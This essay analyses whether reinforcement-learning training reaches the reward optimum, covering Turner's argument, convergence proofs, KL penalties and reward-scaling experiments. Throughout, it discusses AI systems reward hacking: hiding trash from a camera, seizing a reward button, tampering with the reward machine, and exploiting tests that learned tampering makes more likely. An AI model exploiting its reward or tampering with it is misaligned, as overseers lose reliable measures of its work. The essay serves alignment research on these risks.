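*Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)*, a reply from May 2023, accepts the narrower claim that running a policy trained by current methods doesn't necessarily give a system that acts to maximise the reward function. But it points out that the people who design the algorithms do pursue high reward, and also want methods that use less computation and data and work on many tasks without redesign. One of its examples is Dreamer, a general learning algorithm that its designers worked hard to make effective. The reply predicts that a policy trained with Dreamer to find cheese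 in a maze would look more like a reward maximiser than the policies in an earlier maze study, whose researchers only needed an algorithm good enough to produce policies they could examine.

How long the second premise stays true of any given reward depends partly on researchers, who treat it as a defect when an algorithm stalls well below the maximum and look for a better algorithm. In a comment that appears to be his, Turner agrees that this is worth pointing out but thinks the selection people apply is probably too weak to produce policies that care about reward. That answers the worry about motives but not the one about exploits, because a new algorithm can find a higher-scoring exploit even if the policy it produces doesn't care about reward.

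### Many motives behind one behaviour

The trash robot might have learned to put trash in bins, keep floors clear, please its trainer or get the button pressed. If these outcomes always coincide in training, they all earn the same reward. Turner sees no reason to assume in advance that the robot would learn early on to put trash away because doing so leads to reward. If the room were blue, he argues, one could equally ask why it wouldn't learn to put trash away because doing so leads to the wall being blue.

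Selecting for something doesn't guarantee a system that pursues it. This is Turner's first reply to the common objection that training selects for high reward, so we should expect it to produce reward maximisers. Evolution selected for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly an organism's success in passing on its genes, including through relatives, so the same reasoning would wrongly predict that it produced organisms that set out to maximise that fitness.

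In his second reply, he explains why the inference fails, using a case much like the maze of red doors. If an agent gets a reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then selecting for reward selects equally strongly for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. Since the reward doesn't distinguish between these aims, anyone who expects the agent to seek reward needs another reason, perhaps that this aim is the easiest for the network to learn.

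In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Turner relies less on evolution, an analogy he calls "relatively loose", and more on learning within one person's life. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade isn't doing what most reliably triggers his brain's reward system. Turner thinks that past reinforcement built the soldier's loyalty to his friends, and that this loyalty now motivates him directly. He guesses that human cases like this provide about one bit of evidence against trying to align an agent with its reward, enough to roughly double the odds against that plan.

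Christiano gave this evidence less weight. Human brains seem to contain much besides reward learning, so we can infer little about a system trained only for reward from the fact that people don't simply chase it. He also thought people have a fairly strong desire for healthy, successful grandchildren, and that more selection would strengthen it.

His main objection was that if one model scores better than another in training, we have strong reason to expect gradient descent to find the higher-scoring one. In an exchange with Ngo, he described a chain in which doing the task leads people to believe the model did it, which leads to high reward and then to the update. Human judgement is imperfect, so training will include many cases where the reward doesn't match whether the model did the task. In those cases, a policy aimed only at doing the task will score lower than one aimed at the evaluation.

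Turner's point about equal selection therefore holds only for traits that always occur together in training. Red objects and goals may always occur together in a designer's maze, but good work and good ratings often don't. Ngo answered that reward is a hard goal to learn because a policy doesn't observe it during an episode the way it observes text or video, so policies might learn other goals first. Christiano estimated about an even chance that reward-focused policies would appear before AI systems could take over alignment work. Turner replied that a lower loss explains why something should happen but not the steps by which it happens.

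*Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* describes a thought experiment in which someone uses an exploit without wanting the reward. Aliens train a captive human to predict alien text, and after each mistake they operate on the captive's brain to make the right answer more likely. One day the captive notices an answer key the aliens left in view, and uses it to predict almost perfectly from then on. The captive doesn't value the score and only wants the operations to stop. A commenter objected that the captive, unlike an AI, starts with its own goals.

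### Reward as a reinforcement schedule

Turner compares a reward function to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue it carves. A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws. A dog could maximise its treats under this rule without ever standing up, but the rule is still a good one if it leads to a dog that stands on command.

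A reward function can also have a good optimum but reinforce the wrong behaviour. Suppose developers want an AI that cares about people never to leave the lab without permission. They generate test situations where it might leave, and penalise it whenever it does. In one, the AI believes someone outside is dying and there is no time to ask, so it goes to help and is penalised. The penalty matches the rule the developers want, but the update makes the AI less likely to help a dying person. Turner calls this concern mostly theoretical.

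He also thinks the optimum standard is impossible to meet. A capable enough agent could directly change the output of any reward function that runs on a physical machine, so the highest-scoring plan involves tampering. A penalty for tampering doesn't help much if the agent cares about its total score over a long period. Suppose honest work scores 1 a step, while tampering scores -100 a step for ten steps and then 10 a step from then on. After 123 steps, tampering has the higher total.

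If nearly every real reward fails when judged by its optimum, a designer can't use that standard to choose between them. Turner considers the reply that some exploitable rewards may be harder to exploit than others. He answers that such differences disappear under strong enough optimisation, so people who judge by the optimum can't appeal to them. That follows if they mean the optimum over every possible policy. Someone who judges by what a limited optimiser could reach may still care about the difference, though this comes close to Turner's own standard.

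He also objects that Hubinger's definition assumes perfect training and unlimited data. In reinforcement learning, the policy's behaviour determines which data it sees. For example, someone who loves candy and refuses to see dentists will never collect any reward at the dentist's office. "Unlimited data" has no clear meaning for such a learner, unless it means that the learner has to try everything.

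Turner's conclusion changes how we would assess the very simple proposal of rewarding an AI whenever it makes its trainer smile. The proposal fails at once if we judge it by its optimum, since there are terrible ways to produce a smile. But to show that it fails as a reinforcement schedule, we would have to show that no probable sequence of updates from these rewards leads to an AI that cares about and protects people. Turner says nobody knows what the scheme would produce, and he doesn't claim that it would work. He thinks researchers should settle that question before they debate more elaborate rewards.

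The main weakness of judging a reward by what it reinforces is that this is hard to know before training. Ngo objected that improving the reward step by step is one of the few ways developers can move a system towards the thinking they want. Turner replied that he had relatively little idea how to improve a reward in this sense, because he didn't know which rewards produce which thinking. His own standard has the same problem. We can work out at least some optima with pen and paper, as in Marklund and colleagues' three-state example, but to learn what a reward schedule reinforces in a large network, we mostly have to train one and look.

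Turner accepts that for some tasks, such as chess, rewarding the result and letting training work out the rest is fine. He reports that the researcher Rohin Shah compares the usual picture, in which training optimises for reward, to Newtonian mechanics, and the reinforcement picture to quantum mechanics, which is more accurate but harder to reason with. If this comparison holds, the simpler picture will do for a given reward only if it is accurate enough in that case.

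### Flaws that training can reach

The second premise supports Turner's advice to stop worrying about whether objectives are safe to maximise less than it may seem to, because a training run can fall far short of the optimum and still produce a policy that exploits a serious flaw in the reward.

Suppose the robot's trainer watches through a camera and rewards it for a floor that looks clean. Putting trash in the bin earns 1. Pushing it under the sofa is quicker and earns 1.2. Seizing the button would earn 10, but the initial policy does this once in a trillion attempts, so the run never samples it. The robot starts out binning trash 30 per cent of the time, hiding it 30 per cent of the time and otherwise doing nothing, so its average reward is 0.66. With a learning rate of 1, the exact update raises the logit for binning by 0.3 × 0.34, or about 0.10, and the logit for hiding by 0.3 × 0.54,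 or about 0.16. Hiding gains faster from the first step and stays ahead. The run ends with a robot that hides trash and earns close to 1.2, far below the optimum of 10.

The second premise therefore gives us a reason to worry less about the button, but not about the sofa. The conclusion that we should judge a reward by what it reinforces still holds, since by that standard we would reject the reward because of the sofa. But it doesn't follow that a reward becomes safer because training falls short of its optimum. Turner's advice to keep the button away from the robot early in training already assumes that training can reach some flaws.

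The result depends heavily on where training starts. If the robot begins by hiding trash only 1 per cent of the time and still bins it 30 per cent of the time, the average reward is 0.312. The logit for binning then rises by about 0.21 and the logit for hiding by only 0.009, even though hiding earns a higher reward. A short run would produce a robot that mostly uses the bin. But hiding keeps its advantage in reward throughout training, so a long enough run might still produce a robot that hides trash under the sofa.

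## Whether policy-gradient training reaches the optimum: the theory

Turner's second premise is that training explores too little to reach the reward optimum. However, there are proofs that policy-gradient training gets arbitrarily close to that optimum if it runs long enough. The proofs are sound, but they depend on strong assumptions, and the training time required can be far longer than any real run.

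### Proofs that training converges

Agarwal and colleagues gave the first such proof for softmax policies trained with the plain gradient. The proof has four conditions. The policy must be tabular, with a separate logit for every action in every state. The algorithm must follow the exact gradient, which averages over everything the policy might do, instead of an estimate from samples. Every state must have some chance of being the starting state in training. The learning rate can be at most (1 − γ)³/8, where γ is the discount factor. Under these conditions, the expected return from every state converges to the highest possible value.

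This isn't obvious, because expected return isn't a concave function of the logits, and a policy that nearly always takes one action has a gradient close to zero even if that action is bad. The proof first shows that with steps this small, no state's value ever falls, so every value converges to some limit. If one of these limits were below the optimal value, some action would still be better than the policy's average. The gradient for an action's logit is proportional to the action's probability times its advantage, so the gradient could go to zero only if that action's probability did too. Most of the proof goes into ruling this out. Agarwal and colleagues gave no rate of convergence, but they conjectured that the number of steps needed grows exponentially with quantities such as the number of states.

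Mei and colleagues then proved that, in the one-step case, the shortfall in expected reward after t steps is at most a constant divided by c²t, where c is the lowest probability that the best action has at any point in training. They also proved that the plain method can't reduce the shortfall faster than 1/t in the long run, however well it starts.

The value of c can greatly affect how long training takes. Mei and colleagues give an example with three actions worth 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. From initial probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, training gets close to the optimum within 100 steps. If we swap the first two probabilities, training takes more than 7,000 steps just to move away from the second-best action. The initial average reward is about 0.15 in both cases, so the two good actions have similar advantages. But in the second case the 0.9 action is five times as likely as the best one,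 so its logit initially rises more than four times as fast, and the best action loses probability for a while.

Starting from a uniform policy avoids this problem. With K possible outputs, c is at least 1/K, and the shortfall is at most 5K²/t. But a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token answers, so the bound is 5 × 10¹⁰⁰/t, which is too large to be useful for any feasible run. In practice, nobody starts from a uniform policy, because it would write gibberish.

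Language-model training meets some of the conditions of these theorems. If we treat a whole answer as one action, the states are the prompts, and developers can sample all of them. Learning rates are also small. But training doesn't meet other conditions, because the gradients are estimated from samples and no language model has a separate logit for each answer.

Tabular results rely on separate logits, so they don't carry over to policies whose outputs share parameters. *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) notes that when logits are linear in a set of features, there can be exponentially many suboptimal local maxima. It describes convergence as an open question even when the rewards are exactly linear in those features. So for networks, the theory doesn't guarantee that training will reach the optimum, or show that it generally won't.

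### A rare exploit and a less rare one

A case with only two outputs shows how much depends on the starting point. Suppose an honest answer earns 0.9 and an exploit earns 1.0, and let p be the probability of the exploit. The average reward is 0.9 + 0.1p, so the exploit's advantage is 0.1(1 − p) and the honest answer's is −0.1p. Under the exact update rule, the exploit's logit rises at a rate of 0.1p(1 − p), and the honest answer's falls at the same rate, so the gap between them grows at 0.2p(1 − p). Under a softmax, p changes at p(1 − p) times the rate at which this gap grows, which gives

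dp/dt = 0.2 · p²(1 − p)²

One unit of time is one step at a learning rate of 1, or ten steps at 0.1. Integrating this equation gives the time for the exploit to rise from p to one half:

t = 5 · [1/p − 1/(1 − p) + 2 ln((1 − p)/p)]

If the initial policy writes the exploit once in a million attempts, this takes about 5 million units of time, half of which is spent going from one in a million to two in a million. If the initial policy writes the exploit once in a hundred attempts, it takes about 541 units. The two runs have the same reward function, optimum and algorithm, but the first takes more than 9,000 times as long.

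Real training is less predictable because it samples. Suppose a run draws 100,000 answers while p stays at one in a million. The chance that it never draws the exploit, and so never rewards the policy for it, is 0.999999^100,000, or about 90 per cent. With p at one in a hundred, the same number of draws would include about a thousand exploits even if p never rose.

The optimum can therefore be out of practical reach, as Turner says, even in a problem simple enough for a proof to guarantee convergence. But training may reach it easily if the initial policy has already been trained on relevant information. A model whose pretraining data described how to tamper with tests could plausibly write such an exploit far more often than one whose data never mentioned it. A developer who trained the second model and saw only honest answers would have learned very little about how the same reward affects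 the first.

The small difference in reward doesn't offer much protection either. Standard GRPO divides each advantage by the spread of rewards in its group. If seven honest answers in a group earn 0.9 and one exploit earns 1.0, the exploit gets the same advantage as it would if the honest answers had earned 0. Still, training can reinforce the exploit only once the policy has sampled it.

Progress slows again near the optimum. Going from one half to 99 per cent exploit use takes another 541 units, and going from one half to 99.9 per cent takes about 5,060. Each tenfold cut in the remaining honest answers takes roughly ten times as long, which fits the 1/t limit that Mei and colleagues proved. This last stretch hardly matters for judging safety, because a policy that uses an exploit 99 per cent of the time is already unacceptable, even though it has not reached the optimum.

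### When convergence takes exponential time

In the two-output example, the slow run was slow because the exploit started out rare. A long task can be far slower, even from a fair start. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, gave the algorithm every apparent advantage: exact gradients, a uniform initial policy and an equal chance of starting in any state. They then built a problem with no more than three actions in each state and proved that the plain method needs at least

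(c₁/η) · S^(2^(c₂/(1 − γ)))

steps to bring the average shortfall down to 0.07, when each reward lies between −1 and 1. Here S is the number of states, η is the learning rate, and c₁ and c₂ are fixed constants that they don't compute. The term 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon, roughly how many steps ahead the rewards still count. The horizon sits in an exponent of an exponent, so the number of steps grows extraordinarily fast as the task gets longer.

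The problem is a chain of main states, each attached to many auxiliary ones. The time each main state takes is at least about the time taken by the state two places earlier, raised to the power 1.5. Ignoring constants, if the first state takes 1,000 steps, the third takes about 32,000, the fifth 5.6 million and the seventh 13 billion. Li and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the difficulty of credit assignment when rewards come late and the right choice in one state depends on choices in others.

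The theorem shows that the convergence proofs can't guarantee a reasonable running time for every problem. Li and colleagues designed the chain to be hard, so the theorem doesn't show that typical problems are this hard. The theorem also requires an effective horizon of more than 25 steps, so it doesn't apply to a language model that gets a single reward for a whole answer. It may be more relevant to agents that take many actions before they are scored.

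The natural policy gradient, which rescales each step according to how much it changes the policy's probabilities, avoids the problem. Agarwal and colleagues proved that in the tabular case, with exact gradients, this method comes within ε of the best value after at most 2/((1 − γ)²ε) steps, regardless of the number of states. At γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.07, that is about 286,000 steps. Li and colleagues note that PPO builds on the natural policy gradient, and think their result may help explain why PPO works better in practice than the plain gradient.

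In the two-output example, the rescaling removes the factor of probability from the push on each logit. The gap between the logits then grows at a constant rate of 0.1, and an exploit that starts with a probability of one in a million reaches one half after about 138 units of time instead of 5 million. So the plain gradient caused the long delay as much as the reward did. But this calculation uses the exploit's true advantage, which a method that learns from samples can't measure until it has drawn the exploit. Razin and colleagues add that, for a language model, the exact method would also require inverting a matrix with as many rows and columns as the model has parameters. With a billion parameters, the matrix has 10¹⁸ entries.

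Mei and colleagues study another way to speed up convergence, by adding a bonus for keeping the policy's choices spread out. The shortfall then shrinks exponentially. But the bonus changes the target, much as a KL penalty does. The best policy on the new objective gives each output a probability proportional to exp(r/τ), where τ is the size of the bonus. With our two outputs and τ = 0.1, that policy uses the exploit about 73 per cent of the time. Razin and colleagues say that such bonuses often bring no noticeable improvement for language models, because there are so many possible outputs.

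### Rewards that barely separate the likely outputs

The theorems so far concern policies with a separate logit for each action. Razin and colleagues proved a result that covers any network that generates one token at a time through a softmax, as language models do. Their result still assumes exact gradients and very small steps, but it allows for a KL penalty.

The result depends on the reward variance, which measures how much the rewards of the policy's own outputs differ from one another. If the policy nearly always writes outputs with about the same reward, the variance is low, no matter how much better or worse some output it hardly ever writes might be. Razin and colleagues proved that the time for the expected reward to rise by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as

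(average reward variance under the initial policy)^(−1/3)

A 1,000-fold drop in variance therefore raises the minimum time tenfold. This holds for both the proxy reward and the true reward. Researchers already knew that the gradient is small when the variance is low, but a small gradient might grow quickly once training starts. The proof shows that the higher derivatives are also small, so the gradient can't grow quickly and the policy stays near its starting point for a while.

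The bound gives only a minimum training time, and real runs may take much longer. In our two-output example, the variance is 0.01 × p(1 − p). Lowering p from one in a hundred to one in a million divides the variance by about 9,900, so the minimum time becomes about 21 times longer, but the actual time becomes more than 9,000 times longer.

Razin and colleagues then compared reward models by their accuracy, the share of pairs of outputs that they rank correctly. For tabular policies, they proved that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow to raise the true reward, because the model can give almost the same score to everything the policy is likely to write. Training with another reward model can raise the true reward quickly even if that model ranks at most a fraction 2/N of the pairs correctly, where N is the number of possible outputs. The model only has to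 score one good output much higher than all the rest, and the time needed is then at most proportional to one over the initial probability of that output.

They also proved that neither of two reward models need be better in general. Suppose that there are two good outputs, and that each reward model gives a high score to only one of them. A policy that already writes the first output fairly often but almost never writes the second improves quickly under the first model and arbitrarily slowly under the second. For a policy with the opposite habits, the order is reversed. (In experiments by the same group, the best reward model also varied with the language model.)

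This is a serious difficulty for anyone who wants to rate a reward function without reference to a policy. For example, the STARC distance between two rewards bounds how much true reward a policy can lose when its proxy score rises, but it has no term for the initial policy and doesn't measure how quickly the score will rise. The at-optimum standard also leaves out the initial policy. That doesn't make either of them wrong, but a developer can't use them to predict what a training run of a given length will produce.

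### How a mediocre output can hold the policy

Low variance at the start is only one cause of slow training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where the variance starts high and then collapses. The setting is a single prompt, a softmax policy and exact gradients. One output is the best, a second is mediocre and all the others are bad, with rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1 in the paper's experiments.

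If the policy starts out writing the mediocre output far more often than the best one, training first moves almost all of the probability to the mediocre output. Meanwhile the best output becomes rarer, for the same reason as in the three-action example. Once the bad outputs have nearly disappeared, the policy writes almost nothing but the mediocre one, so the gradient is close to zero and the shift to the best output is delayed. Shang and colleagues prove that this delay can be arbitrarily long if the best output starts out rare enough.

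They compare this with a run whose proxy reward gives the mediocre output the lowest score. If q is the initial probability of the best output, training on the true reward takes at least a constant times q^(−14/13), and training on the proxy takes at most a constant times 1/q. The difference between the two grows without limit as q shrinks, but these bounds alone guarantee only a modest ratio, since 14/13 is barely more than 1. The theorem's conditions are also strict. With rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, q has to be below about one in a million.

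The delay can be much longer than the theorem guarantees, even when the best output is not nearly so rare. In an example with three outputs and these rewards, the initial probabilities are 0.001 for the best, 0.939 for the mediocre and 0.06 for the bad. In an approximate solution of the equations, the best output's probability falls from one in a thousand to about one in 76,000 before it starts to recover, and it takes about 425,000 units of time to reach one half. The average reward stays close to 0.8 for most of that time. If the mediocre output earns −1 instead, the best output's probability reaches one half in about 280 units.

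In this example, the initial reward variance is about 0.18 under the true reward and 0.004 under the proxy, yet training on the true reward is about 1,500 times slower. This is consistent with the theorem of Razin and colleagues, who prove that low variance makes training slow, but not that high variance makes it fast. As Shang and colleagues explain, the variance under the true reward collapses when the policy settles on the mediocre output. That variance has fallen to about 0.00001 by the time the best output is at its rarest.

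It isn't clear how often this happens to language models. Razin and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the later paper, say that language models rarely put nearly all their probability on one output. A model might instead get stuck producing one class of mediocre answers, such as programs that pass most of the tests, while still varying the details.

The result also depends on how similar the outputs are. In the policies that Shang and colleagues study, each output has a list of features, and raising the logit of one output also raises the logits of outputs with similar features. If the best and mediocre outputs have opposed features, the delay gets longer, and from some starting points the policy never reaches the best output, even though the network could represent a policy that nearly always produces it. If their features are similar, training on the mediocre output can help the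 policy reach the best one. If their features are extremely similar, the policy may reach the best output only if the mediocre one is also rewarded.

The analysis so far assumes that developers want the highest-scoring output. If that output is an exploit, the same dynamics offer some protection, because the policy can keep giving an honest answer with a reward of 0.8 for a very long time while an exploit with a reward of 1 gets rarer. In the three-output example, if the developer stopped rewarding the honest answer, the exploit would take over after 280 units of time instead of 425,000.

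### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Shang and colleagues use these results to sort the mistakes in a proxy reward by their effect on training. They count an output as a mistake if its proxy reward differs from its true reward. They argue that earlier measures of reward quality treat all mistakes as harmful.

The most familiar harmful error is giving a bad output a higher proxy reward than the best output, which can lead to reward hacking. Another is giving a bad output a middling proxy reward. The best output still scores higher, so the optimum is unchanged, but the policy may get stuck on the bad output before reaching it. Shang and colleagues treat this as a delay, but a developer who stops training during the delay is left with a policy that writes a bad output almost every time.

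Some errors are benign: they have little effect on training. An error is often benign when the output's proxy reward is below the policy's initial average. Suppose the average is 0.7 and the proxy gives a worthless output 0.3 instead of 0. The output still has a negative advantage, and its advantage stays negative because the average reward never falls under exact gradients. Its own reward therefore always acts to lower its probability. The error can still matter if the output shares features with better ones, and an error does matter if it puts the best output below the average.

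Errors on improbable outputs can be benign too. It might seem that they don't matter simply because training never samples them, but Shang and colleagues prove something stronger. Even with exact gradients, where every output contributes to every step, a policy trained on the proxy stays close to one trained on the true reward. If the two rewards differ only on some set of outputs, the two policies stay within ε of each other up to time T as long as the initial probability of that set is at most

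2ε / (Δ · exp(10B²T))

Here ε is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of outputs. Δ is the largest error in the proxy, and B is the length of the longest feature vector.

The exponential in this formula severely limits the guarantee. Suppose the exploit in our two-output example has a true reward of 0, so that Δ is 1, and set B to 1 and ε to 0.01. If the exploit starts with a probability of one in a million, the guarantee lasts for about one unit of time, although the exploit actually stays below 1 per cent for almost 5 million units. For the guarantee to cover 100 units, the initial probability would have to be about one in 10⁴³⁶. If training went on for long enough, the exploit would take over, so an error on a rare output is benign only for a training run of limited length.

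The exploit's probability grows slowly in the two-output example because only the exploit's own reward pushes it up, and that push is proportional to the probability. When outputs share features, training on common outputs can also make a rare one more likely. If this added just 0.01 to the natural logarithm of the exploit's probability per unit of time, the probability would rise from one in a million to one in a hundred in about 920 units. A guarantee that covers shared features has to allow for such growth, which helps explain why it is so conservative.

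Finally, an error can help training by giving a mediocre output a low proxy reward, which can keep the policy from getting stuck on it, as in the run that took 280 units instead of 425,000. Shang and colleagues point out that such an error changes how the proxy ranks policies, so a measure based on ranking would penalize the proxy for it. The proxy in that run is hackable by Skalse and colleagues' definition, yet training on it raises the true reward much faster than training on the true reward does.

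### An experiment with partial credit

When a task has several parts, developers can give credit for each part or only for a complete answer. Shang and colleagues treat the complete answer as the real goal, so partial credit gives a middling proxy reward to outputs that should earn nothing. Their theory predicts that partial credit can do harm if the initial policy writes partly correct answers much more often than complete ones.

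To test this, they took prompts from a standard dataset and added two instructions to each, such as to start the response with a verb. Every prompt in a given dataset had the same two instructions. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, with GRPO under two rewards. One gave 0.5 for each instruction the model followed, and the other gave 1 for following both and 0 otherwise.

When the model initially followed one instruction noticeably more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward could lead it to learn both. When it initially followed the two about equally often, both rewards tended to work well.

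The starting probabilities don't determine the result on their own, though. Shang and colleagues also found cases where the model followed one instruction much more often at first and still learned both quickly with partial credit. In some of these cases, the all-or-nothing reward failed, probably because the model rarely followed both instructions at once. If a model follows one instruction half the time and the other once in a hundred attempts, and the two are independent, it follows both once in 200 attempts, so only about 4 per cent of groups of eight answers would include a success. Shang and colleagues cite other work in which, for tasks that the initial policy almost never solved, starting with partial credit and then switching to all-or-nothing rewards did better than using all-or-nothing rewards throughout.

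The theory may also fit this experiment less closely than it seems to. It assumes that making complete answers more likely makes partial answers less likely, and vice versa. If a network could adjust how often it follows each instruction separately, half a point for the harder one would always push the model towards following it, regardless of how often it followed the easier one. Real networks probably fall between these two cases, and their position may vary with the pair of instructions.

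### Turner's drug example

Turner uses his drug example to argue that we learn nothing about real agents from convergence theorems. He describes value iteration, an algorithm that keeps a table of estimated values for every state and repeatedly updates each state's value from the values of the states it leads to. If cocaine on the other side of the world gives an enormous reward, the state next to the cocaine gains a high value, then the state before that, and so on back to the learner's current state. The learner chooses its actions by these values, so it has to cross the world to take the cocaine.

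He objects that no real agent could try every action and survive. The theorems' conditions therefore don't hold in the real world, and he concludes that the theorems don't apply "even in spirit".

Value iteration is an odd example for an essay about policy gradients, because it uses a model of where every action leads and so can find the drugs without going near them. Policy-gradient methods have no such model. Their convergence results instead assume that training starts some runs in every state, so Turner's learner would sometimes have to start beside the drugs. Agarwal and colleagues left open whether convergence can fail without this assumption. Mei and colleagues showed that it can, using an example in which every state leads only back to itself. If training never starts in one of these states, the gradient for that state's logits is zero, and the policy there never improves.

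Agarwal and colleagues analyse a chain of states that is closer to Turner's story. The learner starts at one end, the reward is at the other, and in every state the policy chooses the forward action less than a quarter of the time. With about 600 states, the exact gradient is smaller than 10⁻⁷¹, even though the policy falls short of the best return by at least about 75 points. A policy-gradient learner starting there gets practically no signal from the reward. They add that algorithms that explore deliberately can solve this chain in a reasonable number of attempts. So Turner is right about rewards as remote as his drugs, at least for the algorithms that his essay covers.

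But "even in spirit" is too strong. The conditions of a convergence theorem are sufficient for convergence, so breaking them removes the guarantee but doesn't show that training will fall short. His reasons for thinking that real agents break them also apply poorly to language models. A model that writes a disastrous answer in a secure test environment isn't destroyed, and training continues with the next prompt. Developers choose the prompts, so they can cover all of them, and a softmax gives every possible answer a nonzero probability.

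In the theorems, an output that scores above average becomes more common, and its growth speeds up as it does so. The same thing happens in real training whenever the policy samples such an output, whether or not the theorems' guarantee applies. Turner's scepticism about the theorems is reasonable for an exploit that the initial policy writes once in a million attempts, over any run of ordinary length, but the theorems may predict the outcome fairly well if the initial policy writes it once in a hundred.

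## How far language-model training gets in practice

Turner's premise is that training rarely reaches the reward optimum. Evidence for it has to show that a run ended while a better-scoring policy was still available. If no better-scoring policy exists, the run has reached the optimum, which counts against the premise. Reaching the optimum is easy to confuse with two other descriptions of a finished run, that the reward has stopped rising and that the policy is still close to the initial one. Neither shows whether the run reached the optimum, because a run can stall below the maximum as well as at it, and a top-scoring policy may lie close to the starting point.

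### How much a KL penalty holds back

Suppose a KL penalty applies to the earlier pair of outputs, an honest answer that earns 0.9 and an exploit that earns 1.0. The formula for the KL-penalised optimum then gives

final odds of the exploit = initial odds × exp(0.1/β)

With β = 0.01, the factor is exp(10), or about 22,000. The penalised optimum then writes the exploit about 2 per cent of the time if the initial policy writes it once in a million attempts, and more than 99 per cent of the time if the initial policy writes it once in a hundred.

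The size of the penalty explains the difference. For a policy that always writes the exploit, the penalty is β times the logarithm of one over the exploit's initial probability. That comes to 0.138 for the one-in-a-million exploit, which is more than the 0.1 of extra reward, but only 0.046 for the one-in-a-hundred exploit. Because of the logarithm, making an exploit a thousand times rarer adds just 0.07, so a slightly higher reward for the exploit can cancel the added protection.

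These figures describe the target of training, and a run may end far from it. In the earlier calculation, the rarer exploit takes millions of units of time to spread under the exact plain gradient, and a penalty doesn't speed that up. So in a run of ordinary length, the slow growth of rare outputs may protect the policy more than the penalty does.

Many runs have no penalty. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, leave it out and say that this matches reports of large-scale training. Such runs usually still clip their updates, as PPO does. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, explain that clipping lets a token's probability rise by at most a fixed fraction in one update, so common tokens can gain more in absolute terms than rare ones. With a limit of 20 per cent, a token can go from 0.5 to 0.6, or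 from one in a million to 1.2 in a million. Because these increases compound, clipping limits how fast the policy moves but not how far it can eventually go. If every update raised the rare token's probability by the full 20 per cent, it would reach one half after about 72 updates.

### Errors with heavy tails

The exploit above gets only slightly more reward than the honest answer. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study the case where a few outputs get far too much reward. They write the proxy reward as the true utility plus an error. A quantity is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. They prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the initial policy, some policies get arbitrarily high proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the initial policy. If the heavy tail comes from the error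 alone, these policies may be no more useful than the initial one.

The proof uses policies that make extreme outputs slightly more common. If the initial policy's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³, rewards above 1,000 occur once in a billion outputs and average 1,500. A policy that produces such outputs 1 per cent of the time gains about 15 in average reward, at a KL divergence of about 0.15. A policy that instead produces rewards above a million, once in 100,000 outputs, also gains about 15, but its divergence is only about 0.0003. If the probability of exceeding t were exp(−t), each of these policies would have a divergence of about 10, so using more extreme outputs wouldn't reduce the divergence.

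This result shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues say that the outcome depends on training dynamics and that these policies are only one family of high-scoring policies. A training run would probably never sample one of the billion-to-one outputs in the numerical example or the equally rare exploit in the first coding example.

The reward models tested also looked light-tailed. Most of the distributions of their scores on 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 sequences written by a chat model were close to normal. A search found sequences that one reward model overrated, but a policy that produced the best of these 1 per cent of the time would have a divergence of about 13 and gain less than 0.03 in reward. A reward with a fixed maximum, such as 1 for passing all the tests, rules out the effect.

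If errors in the reward are light-tailed and independent of true utility, a weak enough penalty gives an optimum with high true utility. But Kwa and colleagues doubt that real errors are independent, and they conclude that the penalty alone can't explain why training on human feedback has worked as well as it has. Bounding the reward doesn't remove ordinary exploits either, as the exploit that earns a reward of 1.0 shows.

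### Reward curves that level off

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how reward grows with computing power. Most of their runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems with checkable answers. They held back 1,000 problems and sampled 16 answers to each of them every 100 training steps. To the average pass rate R after an amount of compute C, they fitted the curve

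R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling the curve approaches, C_mid is the compute at which half the gain has been achieved, and B sets the curve's steepness.

Their longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours and 7,400 steps. A curve fitted to the first half of the run, excluding the earliest part, predicted a pass-rate ceiling of 0.645, and the pass rate did level off near 0.65. A perfect policy would score 1. Part of the shortfall may come from problems the model never trained on, rather than from a failure to maximise the training reward.

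The ceiling also moved when the researchers changed the training method. Computing the network's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, well beyond their error margin of 0.02. The change did not affect the network's size or initial policy, which suggests that the run heading for 0.52 was levelling off below a score that the same network could presumably reach. This supports Turner's premise better than the flat curve does. Longer answers, larger batches and a larger model also raised the ceiling, though the larger model may simply be able to represent better policies.

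Performance levels off partly because some problems stop providing a gradient. If all 16 answers to a problem are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero. Khatri and colleagues found that problems which become easy tend to stay easy, so they dropped any problem with a pass rate of at least 0.9 and got a higher ceiling. Very hard problems are more difficult to deal with, because a group of answers rarely includes a correct one. An average of 0.65 can therefore combine many problems where the policy is close to the maximum with others where it has hardly begun to learn.

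Some runs end before they level off. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-14B, an open model, on mathematics alone and on mathematics with some coding problems. They fitted two curves to the first 200 steps of each run, one with a ceiling and one that rises by the same amount for every doubling of compute. The two curves were often almost indistinguishable over those steps. When they extended training to 350 steps, the mathematics run stayed closer to the curve without a ceiling, while the mixed run flattened.

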